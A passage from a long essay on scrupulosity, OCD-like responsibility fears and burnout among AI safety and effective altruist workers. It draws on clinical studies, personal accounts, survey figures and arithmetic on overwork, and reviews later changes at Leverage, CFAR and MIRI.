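Nadia's calculation is mistaken because it includes only the harm her post might do. A forecast might also prompt a government or a young scientist to start work on safety a year earlier. If *p* is the chance that the post causes the catastrophe and *q* the chance that it prevents one, the expected number of deaths it adds is (*p* − *q*) × 8 billion. She doesn't know whether that number is positive or negative, and the size of the population doesn't affect its sign. Realizing this might give her a second thing to check rather than calm her as it should, because withholding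 the post could also kill people.

Events won't settle the matter either. Someone who fears having left the stove on can come home and see that the house hasn't burned down. Salkovskis contrasts such fears with fears about the distant future, such as burning in hell for a blasphemous thought, which nothing in this life can disprove. Nadia's fear is of the second kind, because if AI goes badly in 15 years, nobody will be able to say whether her post contributed.

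Nadia was not foolish to worry, since a careful researcher also asks somebody competent before releasing work that might be dangerous. But a careful researcher accepts the answer and moves on to something else, while each answer reassures Nadia for only a few hours.

A therapist using Salkovskis's approach would offer her two theories of her problem. The first is that she is a danger to the world. The second is that she is terrified of being one, and that the things she does about the terror make it worse. She has been acting on the first theory for months, and the therapist would ask her to act on the second for three months and see what happens to her life. The therapist wouldn't try to prove the post harmless, because she is already getting repeated reassurance from her friend.

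#### What secrecy takes away

Now suppose that Nadia works somewhere that discourages talk about timelines, as Taylor said people around MIRI did. She can't easily find out that her colleagues have had the same thought and dismissed it. Nobody tells her that the estimate in her post has been common knowledge at two AI companies for a year. She also can't ask anyone else to decide, because that would reveal what she is worried about.

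Sharing a decision does seem to make it easier to bear. In another early study that Salkovskis describes, compulsive checkers felt much less discomfort in their own homes when an experimenter was present, possibly because the experimenter had taken on some of the responsibility. In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, seven patients with OCD linked asking for reassurance to spreading responsibility. But seeking this relief can itself become a compulsion. Nadia needs one informed conversation that ends in a decision, and a twentieth would probably hurt her.

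Salkovskis also found that patients were often reluctant to tell a therapist what their obsessions were, and that some feared saying them aloud would make the feared event more likely. A therapist can usually treat that fear as part of the illness, but among people who worry about infohazards, keeping quiet for that reason is close to official policy. A scrupulous employee who does so would seem discreet, and a manager would have no reason to ask if anything was wrong.

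### When doubt looks like a virtue

In the slides and commentary from her 2019 talk on scrupulosity, the effective altruist Holly Elmore pointed out that compulsions can take forms other than hand-washing. Someone who feels guilty about factory farms may keep looking for ways to make a vegan diet perfectly free of cruelty, and someone who feels undeserving of their money may become more and more frugal.

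One of her own compulsions was doubting herself. She learned it partly from how scientists and rationalists argue. In those arguments, she wrote, "it's a very safe position to say you don't know". Some of her doubts were about specific questions and helped her, while others were a way to relieve her anxiety after exposing an opinion to criticism. The people around her rewarded both kinds because they admired self-doubt.

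Scrupulosity is hard to recognize in a community that wants to reason well, because compulsive doubters say the same things as healthy ones. Elmore described long, distressing spells of moral brooding that people mistake for rational problem-solving. Onlookers might make the same mistake. Nadia's colleagues, for example, could easily praise her for taking the risks of publication so seriously.

Religious communities have had longer than rationalists to learn the difference between conscientiousness and scrupulosity. *The influence of cultural factors on obsessive compulsive disorder* (1994) describes psychiatric outpatients in north Jerusalem, many of them ultra-Orthodox Jews. Religious law there sets exact rules for prayer, food and cleanliness, and often encourages people to repeat a ritual. Yet the patients and their rabbis recognized endless repetition as a sign of illness rather than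 extra holiness. Rationalists have no obvious equivalent of a rabbi, who can tell a worshipper that the prayer counted the first time, to tell them when they have doubted enough.

Elmore thought effective altruism was both good and bad for her. Its talk of priorities assumes that nobody will get everything done, and she had found more respect for self-care there than in other moral communities she had belonged to. But it also made her feel responsible for things she would never have thought of alone, including the entire future. She thought a movement devoted to doing the most good makes it harder to set limits for a scrupulous person with no natural sense of where their duties end.

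### Impact obsession

Two other effective altruists, one of them a therapist with clients in the movement, later described a related pattern on the EA Forum. They called it "impact obsession" and said they had experienced it themselves. Someone with this pattern wants above all to do as much good as possible and bases their self-worth on how much they have done. They worry that they have picked the wrong project, or that their work is doing harm. When they reach a goal, they start comparing themselves with more successful people, so they never feel they have done enough.

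The post was not meant to discourage dedication. It says that most people care too little about the world's problems, and that someone can have nearly all of these traits and still be happy and productive. It considers dedication unhealthy when it is driven by fear, so that people work desperately because they would otherwise feel worthless, and mainly notice their failures. In the healthy form, people already feel acceptable as they are and treat any further good they do as a bonus. The contrast resembles the one between obsessive and harmonious passion.

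The description is useful, but it partly sorts people by how well they are doing, so finding that the healthy group is happier would tell us little. Predicting who will get into trouble would require measuring people's motives first and their health later. A therapist also mostly sees people who are struggling, so her caseload can't show how common the pattern is.

The strongest part of the post explains why these people are hard to help. Therapists often treat perfectionists by strengthening other sources of self-worth. An architect will probably concede that designing the perfect house doesn't matter more than being a good spouse, but the answer is much less obvious when a committed effective altruist weighs being a good spouse against improving humanity's whole future. Such a person may even take up a hobby only because rest will make them more effective, and then find the hobby empty.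 Self-help writers in the community have also addressed this kind of guilt, and their advice often starts from other reasons for caring.

### Do the ideas create scrupulosity?

Heroic responsibility and similar ideas could create scrupulosity in people who would otherwise have been fine, attract people who are already scrupulous, or give people already prone to scrupulosity something new to worry about. The evidence for the last possibility is the most direct, though it comes from other subjects.

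Jones, Wootton and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of climate change on obsessive compulsive checking concerns*, studied 50 people with compulsive checking who sought treatment at a Sydney clinic in 2008 and 2009. Fourteen of them had obsessions about climate change. They checked taps, stoves and light switches, as such patients usually do, but to shrink their carbon footprint or keep their pets from dying of thirst rather than out of fear of a fire or flood. Jones told the NZ Herald, in *Threat of climate change dogs many people who suffer from anxiety disorders*, that the threat of nuclear war had affected some people's mental health in the 1950s. In the Jerusalem clinic, 13 of the 19 ultra-Orthodox patients had religious symptoms, compared with one of the 15 other patients. These symptoms took much the same form as those of non-religious patients.

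AI would fit easily into this pattern. Reid and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1.2% of people have OCD in any given year. At that rate, a community of 3,000 would include about 36 people with OCD, and we should expect some of them to have obsessions about AI even if the community has never made anyone ill. But everyone in the Sydney and Jerusalem studies already had OCD, so neither study could have detected a case caused by climate news or religion.

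Elmore believed that effective altruism selects for scrupulous people, herself included. She remembered giving up meat as a small child, long before she could have joined any such movement, and learning from the relief that rules could make guilt go away. *Religiosity and obsessive–compulsive behavior in Israeli Jews* (Zohar, Goldman and colleagues, 2005) offers some support for her view. It found no link between religiosity and obsessive-compulsive behavior in a representative sample of students, but 31 people who had become more religious than their parents showed more of this behavior than 30 who had become less religious. The researchers suggested that more obsessive people tend to move towards strict observance. Taking up a strict religion as an adult could also make people more obsessive, and the 61 volunteers were not a random sample. Still, hardly anyone grows up in a rationalist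 household, so the community consists almost entirely of converts. If religious converts tend to be more obsessive, rationalists may be too.

There is little evidence that moral ideas cause scrupulosity in people who had no tendency towards it. *Multiple pathways to inflated responsibility beliefs in obsessional problems*, by Salkovskis, Shafran and colleagues, drew on clinical experience to suggest how people might come to believe they are responsible for too much. According to *Assessing the Development of Inflated Responsibility Beliefs*, the suggested routes include having a lot of responsibility as a child and growing up under a rigid, extreme code of conduct, but the origins of the beliefs remained untested. An extreme code that someone discovers at 19 might have the same effect, or it might come too late to matter. Taylor wrote that she became intensely scrupulous in 2017, after about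 two years at MIRI. The timing would fit if the job caused her scrupulosity, or if it worsened a tendency nobody had noticed.

These ideas seem to me most likely to do harm by worsening obsessive tendencies a person already has. Someone whose fear shifts from the stove to human extinction may get worse, because they can no longer check whether the danger has passed. Arntz and colleagues' experiment also suggests that added responsibility is hardest on people who are already prone to OCD.

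To separate the possibilities, researchers would have to measure people before they join. A workshop with too many applicants could choose among them by lottery, and researchers could then follow everyone who applied.

| If the ideas mainly... | Applicants at the start | Those who got in, two years later |
|---|---|---|
| create scrupulosity | Resemble their peers | More symptoms than those who didn't get in |
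| attract scrupulous people | More symptoms than their peers | About the same as those who didn't get in |
| supply the content | Resemble their peers | As many symptoms as those who didn't get in, but more of them about AI |

More than one row could be right. The study would need about 175 people in each group, or roughly six workshops of the size CFAR ran, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. It would also have to track people who left the community, since they may be the ones who were hurt. But a few days at a workshop is much less exposure than two years in a job, and no employer will hire researchers by lottery. For jobs, the closest substitute might be to compare people who took an offer from a place like MIRI with people who turned one down, using questionnaires both groups filled in before deciding.

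## How do urgency and responsibility lead to burnout?

Someone can work on AI risk for years without obsessive fears and still become unable to do the job. Christina Maslach, a psychologist who began interviewing care workers in the 1970s, treats exhaustion, detachment and a sense of being ineffective as three separate parts of burnout. A researcher who is exhausted but still cares about the problem and thinks the research is useful has only one of the three parts.

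In 2001 Evangelia Demerouti and three colleagues proposed the job demands-resources model to explain how work leads to burnout. Demands are whatever takes sustained effort, such as long hours and time pressure. Resources are whatever helps people cope, such as feedback, supportive colleagues and control over how they work. Among 374 workers in human services, industry and transport, heavy demands were linked mainly to exhaustion, and scarce resources mainly to disengagement. The workers answered questions only once, so burned-out people may simply have described their jobs more harshly.

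Urgency is clearly a demand, and heroic responsibility adds to it by removing the point at which a person has done enough. The lack of resources is less obvious, because research on AI risk can look like a comfortable job. Taylor had no trouble with overbooked calendars at MIRI, but people there could go for years without learning whether their work helped, and secrecy kept them from following one another's progress. If the model is right, someone in that position could burn out while working ordinary hours.

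### Values people think they should have

Logan Strohl, a LessWrong writer who had burned out and partly recovered, offered a different explanation in 2023. Strohl thinks effective altruists usually burn out because they spend years satisfying the values they think they should have, while neglecting the ones they actually have.

Strohl uses "values" to mean the drives that get a person to act. Someone might be moved by beauty, novelty and comfort as well as by other people's welfare. Then they learn that a pandemic or an AI might kill everyone. They are terrified, and they correctly reason that hardly anything they value would survive human extinction. So they adopt a new list of values with impact at the top, and over a couple of years they change their job, friends and hobbies to match, giving up designing computer games, for example, because it doesn't help save the world.

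People can burn out when they assume that whatever serves their plan will also give them the energy to carry it out. Collaboration may be vital to reducing AI risk, but someone who has never much enjoyed collaborating won't start wanting to for that reason. Strohl compares acting on this assumption to pouring fuel onto the pavement where an imaginary car is parked. In time, people who keep doing this can barely act at all, even on a free afternoon.

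This model is hard to test because people don't know their own values very well. Strohl had always claimed to value independence, and once learned to butcher a deer after noticing a gap in the skills needed to live without society. Later, Strohl was no longer sure that independence had been a real value. If we learn what people valued only by seeing whether they burned out, the model can explain any outcome. A fair test would record what people enjoy before they take the job.

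One commenter imagined a man who discovers effective altruism, gives up a good deal for it and is happier than before, because he really did care most about helping others. Another had noticed no difference between burnout in effective altruists and in other office workers, and doubted that it needed its own theory. Strohl's theory may not be specific to effective altruism, though, since Maslach and the psychologist Michael Leiter list a conflict of values between worker and job as one of six mismatches that lead to burnout, alongside workload, control, reward, community and fairness. Strohl adds that a worker who sincerely endorses the mission may not see the conflict.

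### Responsibility without power

A commenter called DaystarEld argued under Strohl's post that burnout often comes from "a mismatch between responsibility and power". The more responsible people feel for an outcome, the more power they need over it to keep their efforts from seeming pointless. Effective altruists take on very large problems and tend to absorb the idea of heroic responsibility. Those who find work that visibly helps can do well, but others begin to think they are inadequate.

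DaystarEld, a self-described "huge proponent" of heroic responsibility, warned against taking on problems that you only feel pressured to care about. DaystarEld added that most heroes don't get happy endings, and that people who can't accept failure as a normal part of learning are the most likely to break. Strohl thought something like this was almost certainly part of the explanation for burnout, but couldn't yet see how it worked.

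Research on jobs suggests one possible explanation. In 1979 the sociologist Robert Karasek found, in American and Swedish surveys, that the most strained workers were those with heavy demands and little say over how to meet them. Karasek was measuring control over the working day, which a MIRI researcher had plenty of, since they could choose what to read in the morning and when to go home. But they lacked control over whether a company on another continent built a dangerous AI. Karasek's surveys didn't directly measure that kind of powerlessness, and people in most jobs aren't expected to feel responsible for anything comparable. The intern in Wentworth's car dealership example, for instance, finds out whether the customer got a new part.

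### Tyler Alterman's account

In 2022, Tyler Alterman published a long essay about his own collapse. He had found effective altruism in 2013 through the philosopher Peter Singer. Soon afterwards he read an article that put the cost of saving a child's life at about $800 and proposed dead children as a unit of currency. Alterman had little money, but he reckoned he could raise $800 in a couple of hours, about the length of a movie, and he concluded that watching a movie made him a murderer.

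He began working 12 to 14 hours a day, including weekends. He gave up making art, seeing old friends, phoning his mother and hoping to become a father, and he looked down on colleagues who still cooked elaborate dinners. He asked the article's author to write a sequel about the consequences of wasting time. The author declined and told him that nobody can do effective things all the time "without going crazy".

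After a couple of years, Alterman began to tire. He heard from a friend of Elon Musk's that even Musk made time for fun, and decided he needed maintenance. He let himself watch movies and write poems again, while something in the back of his mind urged, "Refresh me faster!" He danced beside Lake Merritt and wondered how to dance in a useful way. Taking breaks this way left him feeling worse than going without fun had.

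From 2018 to 2021 he spent most of his time lying in bed, and for a while he lost the will to live. He tried therapy, medication, exercise and much else, but the drawback of recovering was that he would have to turn himself back into a machine to serve his purpose. He also tried some of Leverage's experimental therapies. He found the techniques impressive and still uses many of them, but he wrote that the culture behind them made his problem worse because it aimed to remove whatever stopped people from working on the world's biggest problems.

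Asking where his obligation came from helped him. He could find nobody who would punish him for giving it up. He then imagined that the universe had declared him good whatever he did, and asked himself whether he would still pull a drowning child out of a pond. He concluded that he would, and 96% of the 697 people who answered a similar question in his Twitter poll said the same. He decided that he had been forcing himself to do something he already wanted to do, and that he could want it alongside love, music and friends.

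The essay won't persuade philosophers who believe in real moral duties, since a duty doesn't need anyone to enforce it. Wanting to rescue one child from a pond is also very different from wanting to spend 30 years on AI policy. The essay is more convincing as psychology. Working ninety hours a week would exhaust most people, whatever they believed, so the workload could explain his collapse. It is a weaker explanation for the three years when he had stopped working but was still afraid to get better.

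### 50 hours a week or 75

Alterman and Strohl both say in effect that overwork defeats its own purpose. Whether it does depends partly on how much time is left.

Suppose Ines works 50 hours a week and can keep that up indefinitely. Omar works 75 hours a week, burns out after three years and never returns. Both take two weeks off a year. The table shows how many hours each has worked by the deadline, the date after which their work can no longer affect the outcome.

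| Years until the deadline | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| 3 | 7,500 | 11,250 |
| 4.5 | 11,250 | 11,250 |
| 10 | 25,000 | 11,250 |
| 15 | 37,500 | 11,250 |

They have done the same amount of work after 4.5 years, which is Omar's three years multiplied by 75/50. His choice produces more work only if the deadline comes sooner than that. After 15 years, he has done less than a third as much as she has. Someone who is sure that only two years remain, and that they can last that long, therefore has a real argument for overwork.

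If Omar comes back, whether he ends up ahead depends on how long he is away. He is 3,750 hours ahead when he collapses, and he loses 2,500 hours for every year he can't work. If he recovers within 18 months and returns to 50 hours, he stays ahead for good. If he needs three years, roughly what Alterman needed, he ends up 3,750 hours behind. Strohl thought recovery takes several years and perhaps a decade.

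This reasoning holds only if Omar's 75th hour of work in a week is as productive as his 50th. The economist John Pencavel examined records of British munitions workers from the First World War and found that output rose in proportion to hours only up to about 50 hours a week. People who worked 70 hours produced little more than people who worked 56. Making shells isn't much like research, but there is no obvious reason to think fatigue harms research less.

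If Omar's 75 hours a week produce as much as 56 good ones would, he and Ines are level after three years and four months, and he falls behind if he needs more than about four months to recover. If his errors also take his colleagues ten hours a week to find and fix, his net contribution falls to 46 hours and he is behind Ines from the first week. In research, undetected errors matter most because other people build on them.

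#### When nobody knows the deadline

Omar can't know how many years he has before the deadline. Suppose it is either three or 15 years away, and that he would need three years to recover from overwork. If his extra hours are as productive as the rest, he should overwork only if he thinks the short deadline is more likely than not. If he gets only as much done in 75 hours as he would in 56 productive ones, he needs to be at least 88% sure that the deadline is three years away.

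He might answer that an hour's work matters more if the deadline is short, since fewer people will have had time to help. That could be true, and it would lower the confidence he needs. But later hours can be worth more than early ones, because researchers learn what to work on. A safety researcher in 2026 can run experiments on AI systems that didn't exist in 2017.

The forecast that Taylor heard about at Asilomar in early 2017 gave 5 to 15 years. Someone who took the low end seriously and worked like Omar would have collapsed in early 2020 and fallen behind Ines in total hours worked by the middle of 2021. When the five years ended in 2022, there was still a great deal to do, and by late 2026 Ines would have worked more than twice as many hours as that person.

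When a predicted deadline passes, people usually replace it with a later one. If Omar expects the end in three years, and three years later expects it in another three, the table favors overwork each time he consults it, yet he ends up in one of the bottom rows. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) described an urgency on LessWrong that always seems to be rising but keeps returning to the same place. One commenter there agreed that very short forecasts were getting more than their share of coverage, which would make the deadline feel nearer than most forecasters thought it was. Still, AI has advanced very quickly since 2022, and someone who was too early once may be right the next time. But a person who wore themselves out for the first deadline has less energy to work with if the second one is real.

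Not knowing how much time is left can itself be a strain. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, on the EA Forum, describes Bella, an anxious newcomer who can't tell whether there is one year left or five. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes her more anxious.

*Mental health on the (AI) periphery* is a short LessWrong post by a newcomer to AI safety about neglecting one's mental health (makataomu, 2026). The newcomer had repeatedly mistaken signs of a problem for failures of discipline. They put off writing the post for about six months, partly "because timelines seemed short" and partly because they doubted anyone would benefit. The post is for others who are early in their careers and far from the main AI safety networks.

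The post takes six minutes to read. Even if AI makes all such work irrelevant in two years, spending a few hours on it would have meant losing almost nothing, and other newcomers could have used the advice during the six months of delay. makataomu still expected AI soon, but had come to think that people can improve their lives fairly quickly. It makes sense to compare how soon an improvement helps with how soon AI is expected. If 20 hours of looking after yourself gives you back five useful hours a week, you recover the time in a month, which is much shorter than nearly anyone's forecast.

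### How common is burnout?

The most recent figures on people who work on AI risk come from a small survey by the team of Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website ClearerThinking. He discussed the survey with host Luisa Rodriguez in an interview recorded in June 2026 for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question. They worked on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes, and most were between 25 and 45.

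Of those respondents, 59% said they had some experience of burnout, 68% had trouble switching off after work, and 56% experienced guilt. The median respondent picked six psychological problems from a list. Just over half (52%) said such problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. One respondent described swinging between frantic work and deep burnout, and another wrote that "'I did enough today' almost never arrives".

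These percentages are rough. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (Hazell, 2026) reports that the survey had 80 respondents. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of 59% would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from 48% to 70%. This sample wasn't random, because people chose whether to take part, and the published figures don't include a response rate. If people who had burned out were twice as likely to answer as people who hadn't, the true share would be about 42%. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as burnout, and Greenberg pointed out that the word can mean anything from lost motivation to being too stressed to function.

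The survey had no comparison group either. A commenter on Hazell's post suggested comparing it with studies of young academics, which an AI model had collected. In an international *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science over mental health concerns related to their work. A review covering 15,626 doctoral students found that 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression, while 29% of Greenberg's respondents reported hopelessness or depression. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, but people working to prevent extinction don't look obviously worse off than young academics.

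The commenter concluded that distress in AI safety might come mostly from long hours, competition for status and insecure careers, although feeling responsible for the world is a more flattering explanation. Someone else objected that academia is badly paid and insecure, whereas AI safety has plenty of money, so similar distress in AI safety must have another cause.

The first commenter replied with an estimate that AI safety organizations had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, and a projection of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, many lasting only months. A count of workers isn't directly comparable to a yearly number of places, but temporary work is evidently a large part of the field. Of 18 people who had finished an extended fellowship at MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, about 17% were unemployed five months later. These figures weaken the objection,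 but they don't show that the stakes are harmless. Job insecurity and high stakes may also reinforce each other, since it is hard to take time off when you believe the world is in danger and your funding is about to end.

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) offers some evidence that the stakes matter too. Its author spent the summer at Constellation, an office shared by many AI safety organizations, and saw a fair amount of burnout among people on a residency there. One resident arrived ready to change their life for the field, but burned out quickly and went back to a more conventional path. Workload alone didn't seem to explain the burnout. Residents' colleagues discussed AI over lunch, and their housemates and the people at parties worked on it too. A senior program manager suggested that burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because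 the moral stakes make it hard to disengage. Both the author and the manager were giving their impressions of one intense place.

Rodriguez said in the interview that part of her guilt about resting came from feeling that she might be one of the few people who could make a difference. She thought that, realistically, a few extra hours in a given week wouldn't decide anything. She also noticed that she wanted her manager to admire her for working hard. Plenty of people in ordinary jobs want that too, so even in one person's case it is hard to say how much of the pressure to work comes from the mission.

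Comparing AI safety researchers in permanent jobs with software engineers on similar contracts and hours could help separate these explanations. The engineers' burnout rate isn't a fixed baseline, though, since burnout rose by 11 percentage points in a single year in a survey of technology workers by Lenny's Newsletter (2026).

Surveys of effective altruists in general suggest less harm. According to *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, most respondents to the large 2022 survey of the movement said their involvement had been neutral or good for their mental health. Some of Greenberg's respondents said the same about their work, and felt less anxious once they were doing something about the problem. But people who had left the movement because it hurt them were unlikely to answer the 2022 survey. The report on the *EA Survey 2022* raises a similar concern about its finding that average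 satisfaction with the community was 7.16, down slightly from 7.26 in 2020.

Surveys devoted to mental health attract people interested in the subject, which can skew the results. *EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis*, which covers 303 people who answered in 2018, warns readers not to take its estimates at face value. Respondents to a 2023 survey rated their satisfaction with life at 6.6 on average, compared with 7.3 for people in the European Union in 2018. The comparison is rough because women and highly engaged members were overrepresented in the 2023 survey, and the pandemic fell between the two dates. Rethink Wellbeing's *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026* invited everyone who engages with EA ideas, whether thriving or struggling, and promised results within the year.

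There is less evidence on burnout among rationalists specifically. Reader surveys run by LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blog have included questions about diagnosed conditions such as depression, but a burned-out person may not have such a diagnosis. None of the surveys described here looks specifically at MIRI, CFAR or Leverage, and running them now could not directly measure the condition that people who worked there in 2017 were in at the time.

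## What did organizations and members change, and did it help?

Some responses to guilt, overwork and breakdown were advice for individuals. Others changed how an organization ran, or tried to protect people in the wider community who didn't work for any of the organizations. The advice mostly came first, and some of it predates the 2021 accounts by years.

### Advice against guilt

Nate Soares published most of *Replacing Guilt*, a series of blog essays, in 2015, the year he took over as MIRI's executive director. He thinks of guilt as a threat people make against themselves. The threat works if it prevents the behavior, as when someone never hits a friend because they know how terrible they would feel. But a researcher who watches videos until two in the morning, feels guilty, and does it again the next night is suffering from a threat that has already failed. Soares advises people in this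 position to study when the behavior happens instead of relying on guilt. They might notice that they do it after skipping dinner, and eating dinner is easier than resisting temptation at midnight.

He also asks readers to stop accepting "I should" as a reason to act. Someone who thinks they should work on Saturday compares what would happen if they did with what would happen if they didn't, and does whichever they prefer on reflection. This relies on people already caring enough about the work to do it without forcing themselves. Tyler Alterman reached a similar conclusion after his collapse.

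Nobody seems to have tested the essays, but psychologists have tested a related idea, self-compassion. Juliana Breines and Serena Chen (2012) gave students a vocabulary test so hard that most did badly. They encouraged some of the students to be kind to themselves about it, and those students studied longer for a second test than the others. Madeleine Ferrari and colleagues (2019) combined 27 randomized trials of programs that teach self-compassion and found that self-criticism fell by about half a standard deviation more than in the comparison groups. So people can probably give up some guilt without becoming lazy. But studying for a vocabulary test is very different from trying to prevent human extinction. Later essays in Soares's series also praise desperation and defiance, so a reader could lose the guilt and still work to exhaustion.

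In *Pain is not the unit of Effort* (2020), the mathematician alkjash criticized a different habit, that of judging how hard you are trying by how bad you feel. People can learn this from experiences like alkjash's childhood evenings studying mathematics. alkjash's mother suggested a break if the child seemed tired, but added hours if the child looked cheerful for too long, which she took as a sign of effort to spare. alkjash proposes that pain usually means you are doing something wrong, and that you aren't trying your best if you're unhappy, because happy people have more energy. The first rule removes a reward for suffering, but the second could backfire, since an exhausted person may now also feel guilty about being unhappy.

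In July 2022 Anna Salamon wrote about people who had put parts of their lives on hold because AI was an "emergency". She argued that what you should give up depends on how long the emergency will last and whether anyone knows what to do. Skipping sleep, exercise and time with friends borrows from the future, which makes sense for an afternoon but not for a decade. People can respond to a house fire at full speed because there is a known procedure. Nobody has a procedure for AI risk, so those working on it need spare attention to notice things they weren't looking for, and panic uses up that attention.

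Her argument fits the arithmetic of Ines and Omar, and she had herself led exercises that left people feeling desperate about extinction. Salamon later thought the post explained why panic was counterproductive but didn't give people an accessible alternative.

Yudkowsky was even less hopeful about teaching his own approach, which he described in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025). He regards going mad at the end of the world as a clichéd story and refuses to act it out. He also reminds himself that the end of the world is not about him. Finally, he decided to be sane. He believes people partly follow internal scripts about what they will do next, and he wrote his without a breakdown.

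The second of these methods contradicts Harry's speech to Hermione fairly directly, because someone who believes that everything is always their fault has made the end of the world about themselves. Yudkowsky's sanity is poor evidence that the methods work, since he may have a stable temperament. Telling people to decide to be sane could also do harm if someone in early psychosis took it as a reason to put off seeing a doctor.

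### Leverage after 2019

When Leverage 1.0 ended, Geoff Anders kept the name for a much smaller institute that mainly studied the history of science. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who joined that year after running the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote on the EA Forum that the new institute was centrally managed, whereas the old teams had mostly managed themselves. Many of those teams became independent groups. She apologized to outsiders who had felt that Leverage's staff were judging whether they were useful, and offered a feedback form that people could fill in anonymously.

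By 2021 Leverage had four employees, who worked from their own homes, according to Hesketh-Rowe's *Updates from Leverage Research* (2021). It had also stopped doing new psychological research. In an FAQ, Leverage Research (2023) said it now had standard organizational practices with "much clearer boundaries between work and life" and had adopted "Google 20% time", which usually means people spend a fifth of the week on projects they choose. The FAQ doesn't give working hours.

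These changes address much of what made the old Leverage dangerous, since an employee's manager is no longer likely to also be their housemate and therapist. It is hard to judge whether the new rules work, because four people writing about the discovery of electricity have little opportunity to repeat the events of 2018, with or without the rules.

Complaints were harder to handle. In September 2021, Hesketh-Rowe wrote on LessWrong as the human resources representative of Leverage Research. She said that it still had no policy on who could date whom, that she expected to develop one, and that anyone who knew of harm or abuse should email her in confidence. She also handled public engagement, and had written that she hoped to vindicate the people of Leverage 1.0 after years of criticism. Someone had to do two jobs because the team had only four people, but a former employee with a complaint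 would have been sending it to the person responsible for Leverage's reputation.

One commenter wrote that the people Leverage had hurt most might expect it to use their statements to defend itself and discredit them. Another suggested having a third party pass the information on. Hesketh-Rowe also said that charting had always been voluntary, contradicting *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*. Someone replied that individual trainers had made clear that they expected charting, whatever the official policy. If so, a written rule would have protected people only with enforcement from outside the trainer's team.

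Leverage's inquiry estimated that three to five of about 45 people (7% to 11%) had "very negative experiences". It identified seven mistakes, including disdain for conventional wisdom, too much tolerance for conflict, and too much reliance on psychological solutions. Leverage Research still disputes much of Zoe Curzi's account but accepts that she had negative experiences.

The inquiry also concluded that psychological self-improvement is "broadly safe to explore", and planned to release charting to the public with a list of known dangers. That conclusion seems too confident. The inquiry attributed the bad experiences to several causes, including the project's collapse, but could not show that the techniques would have been safe without the other causes. The list of dangers should help people who use charting on their own more than people who use it with their boss in the room.

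### CFAR starts again

CFAR had a public failure before Jessica Taylor's essay. In 2018 several people made accusations of abuse against a man who had been involved in CFAR's events. A panel of CFAR alumni had already considered complaints about him and had not kept him away. CFAR later published an account of its mistakes in the case. Some of the panel's members knew the community well, which presumably helped them understand what they heard, but they still made the wrong decision.

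At some point CFAR also held an internal postmortem. Little about it is public, and people on LessWrong disagreed about who attended. One participant thought that all but one of the others had worked for CFAR in some sense. A critic who had once been a guest instructor but wasn't invited knew of several attendees who had never worked for CFAR. The critic saw no value in such meetings unless they led to improvements that outsiders could see, and the participant called this fair.

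In 2025 CFAR announced its first main workshops after "about five years of hibernation" and asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality" instead of "the Center", because it wanted to be "visibly not trying to be the one canonical locus". The name change won't do much by itself, but with it CFAR rejects the idea that only one organization can do the work, which Curzi called a rarity narrative.

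Salamon had also persuaded CFAR to drop its Internal Double Crux technique, in which people hold a dialogue between conflicting parts of themselves. She had heard several stories suggesting that it made people less healthy, especially if they used it often. She thought that in some people, the part that wanted to save the world learned to trick the parts that wanted other things. Her evidence was anecdotal, but CFAR had plenty of other exercises, so it lost little by dropping one that might be hurting people.

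In the 2025 discussion about psychosis, Salamon said CFAR would look after people at its events and immediately afterwards, and would think about whether the habits it taught were healthy for the communities its participants came from. It would not otherwise try to look after the Bay Area community, and she didn't want it to appear to take on more than it expected to do. This is close to the opposite of heroic responsibility. It is also more honest than a promise to look after everyone, and it lets people know that they may need to make other arrangements.

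According to CFAR's fundraising page, each pilot workshop lasted four and a half days and had about 25 paying participants, seven staff and five volunteers, or roughly one helper for every two participants. After two workshops in late 2025 and early 2026, *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) announced another for 30 September to 4 October.

Even if nobody came to harm at any of the three, we would learn very little about safety. If the old format caused a serious breakdown in one participant in 500, there would still be an 86% chance that none of 75 participants had one. CFAR would need about 1,500 participants without a breakdown before we could be 95% confident that the new format's rate was below one in 500.

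People who know CFAR disagree about how much it has changed. One supporter was glad that about two-thirds of the material came from the original workshops, and thought CFAR had correctly identified several of its old problems. A former employee doubted that it would take proper care of participants. He said that several people who worked there in both 2017 and 2025 had often had their own agendas, which could come before participants' interests. Another person with experience of the old CFAR recalled that fixing problems one at a time had never dealt with their underlying cause.

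In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon invited readers to describe how CFAR had helped or harmed them and to guess at its blind spots. But outsiders have little information to base their answers on. A participant wrote *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* partly because there was "surprisingly little information online" about what happens at a workshop.

### MIRI becomes less secretive

MIRI doesn't seem to have published an inquiry into its staff's experiences or a list of changes meant to protect them. Its documented changes were to leadership and strategy. In 2023 Malo Bourgon, who had run its operations, became chief executive, and Soares became president. MIRI then made warning the public and governments its main task, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

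MIRI adopted the new strategy because it thought research alone would not succeed in time. The change may also have reduced the isolation that Taylor described, since an organization that wants everyone to hear its argument has less reason to stop its employees from discussing it. Salamon, who had criticized the message of the old essays and the novel, thought the new book presented AI risk as important without belittling the rest of readers' lives. But MIRI's message about the danger is as frightening as ever, and there is no public evidence on how its current staff are coping.

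### What trials of burnout programs found

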